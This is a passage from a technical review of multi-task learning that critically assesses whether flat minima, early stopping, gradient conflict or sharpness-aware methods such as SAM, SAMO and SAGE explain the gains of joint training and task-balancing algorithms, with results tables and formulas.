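Joint training led to sharper solutions on all seven tasks, including the three that improved. The medium mammals and fish tasks had almost the same changes in sharpness and coherence, yet accuracy fell by 2.9 points on one and rose by 3.5 on the other. On CelebA, sharpness rose by about 0.3 on each of the four attributes affected, but two improved and two got worse. On FashionMNIST, both extra tasks lowered the three measures or left them about the same, though one task helped and the other harmed.

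Mueller and colleagues test whether each measure moves in the right direction. This test is strict, because a measure could fail it by rising on every task and still be related to accuracy by rising most on the tasks that joint training harms. Across the seven tasks in the table, the changes in sharpness and accuracy have a correlation of about −0.7, but it becomes positive without the fruit and vegetables task and the outdoor scenes task. Seven tasks are too few to settle the matter, though they give little support to the idea that joint training helps by finding flatter minima.

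### What the balancing algorithms changed

The claim about balancing algorithms should be tested against training with equal weights. Mueller and colleagues trained networks with MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm on three sets of tasks and recorded the lowest training loss as well as the other three measures. Test accuracy did not change significantly on most tasks. On CIFAR-100, it changed significantly on only four of the 20 tasks.

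The algorithms often ended with a higher training loss than equal weights. This confirms, on new tasks, Kurin and colleagues' observation that some balancing algorithms stop short of the training optimum. But Mueller and colleagues found little correlation between stopping early and better test performance, although they give no coefficient. None of the other measures consistently rose and fell with test performance either.

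On CIFAR-100, PCGrad ended with a higher training loss, lower sharpness and a lower Fisher trace than equal weights on all four affected tasks. According to the early-stopping and flat-minimum accounts, all four should have improved, but some got worse.

A defender of those accounts could reply that regularisation helps only tasks that overfit and hurts the others, so PCGrad might have regularised all four tasks and over-regularised some of them. Supporting this reply would require evidence that the tasks that improved were the ones that overfitted under equal weights, but Mueller and colleagues do not report that comparison. Even if the reply is right, weight decay is a better regulariser than an algorithm that regularises tasks whether or not they need it, because weight decay can be tuned.

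The flat-minimum explanation also remains partly untested. Its proponents applied it mainly to random loss weighting and GradDrop, the algorithms that deliberately add noise. Mueller and colleagues tested neither of these. They tested PCGrad, which adds some randomness, and MGDA and GradNorm, whose only randomness comes from the choice of batch.

### Gradient conflict

Many balancing algorithms try to reduce gradient conflict, on the assumption that conflict lowers test performance. To test this, Mueller and colleagues picked three CIFAR-100 tasks (flowers, fish and one of the two vehicle groups) and trained each with randomly chosen other tasks, for totals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine similarity between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient, where a lower value means more conflict.

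More gradient conflict went with worse values of all three measures, with absolute correlations between 0.59 and 0.83. But test accuracy was only weakly correlated with gradient similarity for flowers and vehicles (about 0.2 in absolute value, not significant). For fish the correlation was 0.76, apparently in the unexpected direction, since accuracy was highest with the set of extra tasks that conflicted most.

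The number of tasks complicates these results, as it complicated Gama and Grassi's measure of interference. Perpendicular gradients of equal length would give a similarity of 0.71 with two tasks but only 0.22 with twenty, which is close to the range Mueller and colleagues observed. Much of what they call conflict may therefore reflect the number of tasks, and the result for fish may only mean that fish benefits from having many other tasks. Judging from the p-values, they had about 30 networks per target task, too few to detect a weak correlation reliably.

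*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradient conflict shows how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. Otherwise, differences between gradients may reflect differences between the inputs. The paper reports a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training when tasks share examples. The CIFAR-100 tasks each have their own images, so by this argument their gradients can't show how the tasks are related. The weak correlations for flowers and vehicles may therefore not carry over to CelebA or Cityscapes, where every image has labels for all the tasks.

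Joint training can hurt even when gradients don't conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), joint training made predictions worse, although the gradients for electrical resistivity and hardness had an average cosine similarity of −0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.028. Values this close to zero mean the gradients were nearly perpendicular, though the paper interprets the negative sign as a hint of slight conflict. The amount of data seems to have mattered more. As the number of resistivity examples rose from 5,000 to 25,000, the share of the variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

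### How far the measurements reach

All of this evidence is correlational. Mueller and colleagues did not change sharpness while holding everything else fixed, so larger differences in the information that tasks provide could mask a real but modest effect of flatness. They also suggest that joint training may take a network into regions that single-task training never reaches, in which case comparing sharpness between the two would not be informative.

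The statistical evidence is also weak. A difference counted as significant if the ranges of two standard deviations around the averages did not overlap, but each setting used three random seeds, which give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The models were also modest, from a small convolutional network for clothing images to RoBERTa-Base, a 2019 language model, for GLUE.

Reducing each training run to one number per measure adds further uncertainty. The main text describes averaging sharpness over the last 20 checkpoints, while an appendix describes comparing only checkpoints with similar training losses. Joint networks usually end with a higher loss, and all three measures tend to shrink as the loss falls, so averaging the last 20 checkpoints could make joint networks look sharper just because they had trained less far. Comparing checkpoints at similar losses avoids this.

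Sharpness is a disputed predictor of generalisation even for single-task networks. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which sharpness did not track generalisation, and some in which it mainly reflected the learning rate. It is therefore not very surprising that sharpness does not explain the gains from joint training.

These results do not test the norm-based account of joint training, because Mueller and colleagues did not measure parameter norms. A network can become sharper by their measure while its $\ell_{1,2}$ norm falls. They also tuned only the learning rate and batch size, and mention no weight decay, which supplies the explicit part of the norm penalty in most of the proofs. A direct test would train joint and single-task networks with and without weight decay and compare the norms of their solutions at equal training loss.

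### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tests the value of flatness by intervening instead of observing. It looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

At each step, SAM moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and takes a step with that gradient. To a first approximation, this minimises $L+\rho\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, so it penalises steep slopes. SAM takes about twice as long as ordinary training because every step needs two gradients.

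In *Improving Multi-task Learning via Seeking Task-based Flat Regions*, Phan, Tran and colleagues (2022) applied SAM to each task separately. They split each task's SAM gradient into the ordinary gradient and the part that leads towards flatter regions, then ran a balancing algorithm on each part. On CelebA, this lowered MGDA's error from 9.96 to 9.22 per cent, and the errors of PCGrad, CAGrad and IMTL from 8.52–8.88 to 8.22–8.24 per cent. Those three algorithms then performed almost equally well, as one would expect if they had differed mainly in how much they overfitted. Phan and colleagues did not test equal weights with this method.

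Their method also reduced gradient conflict on a two-task problem that combines a digit with an item of clothing. The two gradients came to conflict in more than half of the measurements under ordinary training, but that share approached zero with the new method. Yet the best joint network still scored 93.5 per cent, against 93.9 for separate networks trained without SAM, so removing conflict was not enough to make up for sharing an encoder.

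*SAMO* (Ban, Subramani and Ji, 2025) did include equal weights. On eight CelebA attributes, plain SAM reduced the largest curvature of the loss from 471.7 to 168.1 after 15 passes and raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.2 per cent. After five passes, SAM had already made the loss much flatter but had not improved accuracy.

Their own method, SAMO, perturbs the parameters differently for each task, using a mixture of the average gradient and an estimate of that task's gradient. The table shows its effect on equal weights, MGDA and FairGrad, a balancing algorithm that tries to divide progress fairly among the tasks. The scores are again average percentage changes in performance relative to single-task networks.

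| Method | Cityscapes, 2 tasks | NYUv2, 3 tasks | CelebA, 40 tasks | QM9, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −22.6 | −5.6 | −4.2 | −177.6 |
| Equal weights with SAMO | −14.3 | −2.9 | −0.7 | −141.8 |
| MGDA | −44.1 | −1.4 | −14.9 | −120.5 |
| MGDA with SAMO | −4.3 | +2.2 | −9.6 | −96.8 |
| FairGrad | −3.9 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −57.9 |
| FairGrad with SAMO | +0.6 | +6.6 | +0.7 | −53.0 |

If FairGrad beat equal weights mainly by reducing overfitting, equal weights with SAMO should come close to plain FairGrad. On CelebA, adding SAMO closed about 90 per cent of the gap. On the other three datasets it closed between a quarter and a half, so most of FairGrad's advantage there probably comes from something else. This agrees with Gama and Grassi's results on QM9 and the harder version of Cityscapes, where fixed weights copied from the algorithms recovered almost all of the gain.

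An algorithm that already regularises should gain less from SAMO than equal weights do. FairGrad gained less on all four datasets, although a method that starts with better scores also has less room to improve. MGDA gained more than equal weights on three of the four. Since MGDA is among the algorithms that most clearly stop short of the training optimum, this suggests that stopping short did not give it the benefits of flatness. Cityscapes exaggerates the effect, because MGDA's depth error there was two and a half times that of a single-task network, which looks more like failed training than overfitting.

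Task-specific information may contribute little to SAMO's success on CelebA. On that dataset, plain SAM on the average loss closed only about a quarter of the gap between equal weights and FairGrad, and SAM with each task's exact gradient closed about a third. To save time, SAMO replaces the exact gradient with an estimate along a random direction. It compares the task's loss a short distance either way along that direction, then rescales the result in each layer to the length of the average gradient. After the rescaling, only the sign depends on the task, so the task-specific part of the perturbation is mostly noise. Adding random noise to the parameters is a form of regularisation that also works for single-task networks. Ban and colleagues do not compare SAMO with added noise alone, or with tuned weight decay or dropout.

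### Flatness and agreement between gradients

Perhaps no single measure predicts test accuracy because two of them matter jointly. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, make this argument for networks trained on several distributions, which can be tasks or sources of images. They assume that the $K$ training distributions are a random sample from a larger population, and that small random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs the trained parameters. Near the best solution for the whole population, the expected excess loss is approximately

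$$\frac{1}{2K}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\bar H).$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the loss, and $\Sigma_g$ measures how much the gradients differ between distributions. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

With one parameter, curvature $h$ and gradient variance $v$, the formula becomes $v/(2Kh)+\sigma^2h/2$. For $K=4$, $v=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the excess loss is 0.25 at $h=1$. It rises to 0.53 if the minimum is either four times flatter ($h=0.25$) or four times sharper ($h=4$). A flat minimum is robust to noise in the parameters, but its location is uncertain because a slight disagreement between the sampled distributions moves it a long way.

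Ballas and Diou also show that flatness and agreement can vary independently. Suppose distribution $e$ has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^\top A\theta+b_e^\top\theta$, where the vectors $b_e$ average to zero. The matrix $A$ alone determines the curvature, and the $b_e$ alone determine how much the gradients disagree. Either term of the formula can therefore be arbitrarily small while the other grows without limit, so an algorithm that controls only one term cannot guarantee a low excess loss.

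This could help explain why Mueller and colleagues found no single predictor. They tested sharpness and gradient conflict separately, and their measure of conflict ignores curvature, whereas the formula gives disagreements more weight along flat directions. But the theorem concerns generalisation to new distributions and assumes each training distribution is fully known, while overfitting on CelebA or Cityscapes comes from having limited examples of fixed tasks. The first term describes the sampling of tasks, which doesn't occur when training and testing use the same tasks. The second term exists only because the theorem adds noise to the parameters, so with $\sigma=0$ the formula would not favour flatness. The claim that both properties are necessary therefore depends on those assumptions.

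Their algorithm, SAGE, is designed to produce both properties. It perturbs each layer's weights equally along all the main directions of the layer's gradient, and it adds more noise to the update when the tasks' gradients agree less. Ballas and Diou acknowledge they have not proved that either step reduces the corresponding term of the formula.

SAGE did best in tests on image sources absent from training, which is the setting the theorem fits best. Averaged over five collections, it reached 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.2 for SAM and 75.5 for ordinary training. Most of the gain seems to come from the perturbation. On one collection, removing the noise lowered accuracy from 87.1 to 86.8 per cent, while replacing the new perturbation lowered it to 86.3.

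The case for needing both is weaker on multi-task benchmarks. SAGE improved the overall scores of equal weights, MGDA and FairGrad on both NYUv2 and Cityscapes. But according to Ban and colleagues' figures, plain SAM on the average loss, which targets only flatness, did better than SAGE in three of those six comparisons. When Ballas and Diou added SAGE to networks that already used SAMO, the overall score got worse in five of six cases. The two perturbations may have interfered with each other, so a cleaner test would add only the noise that depends on gradient disagreement.
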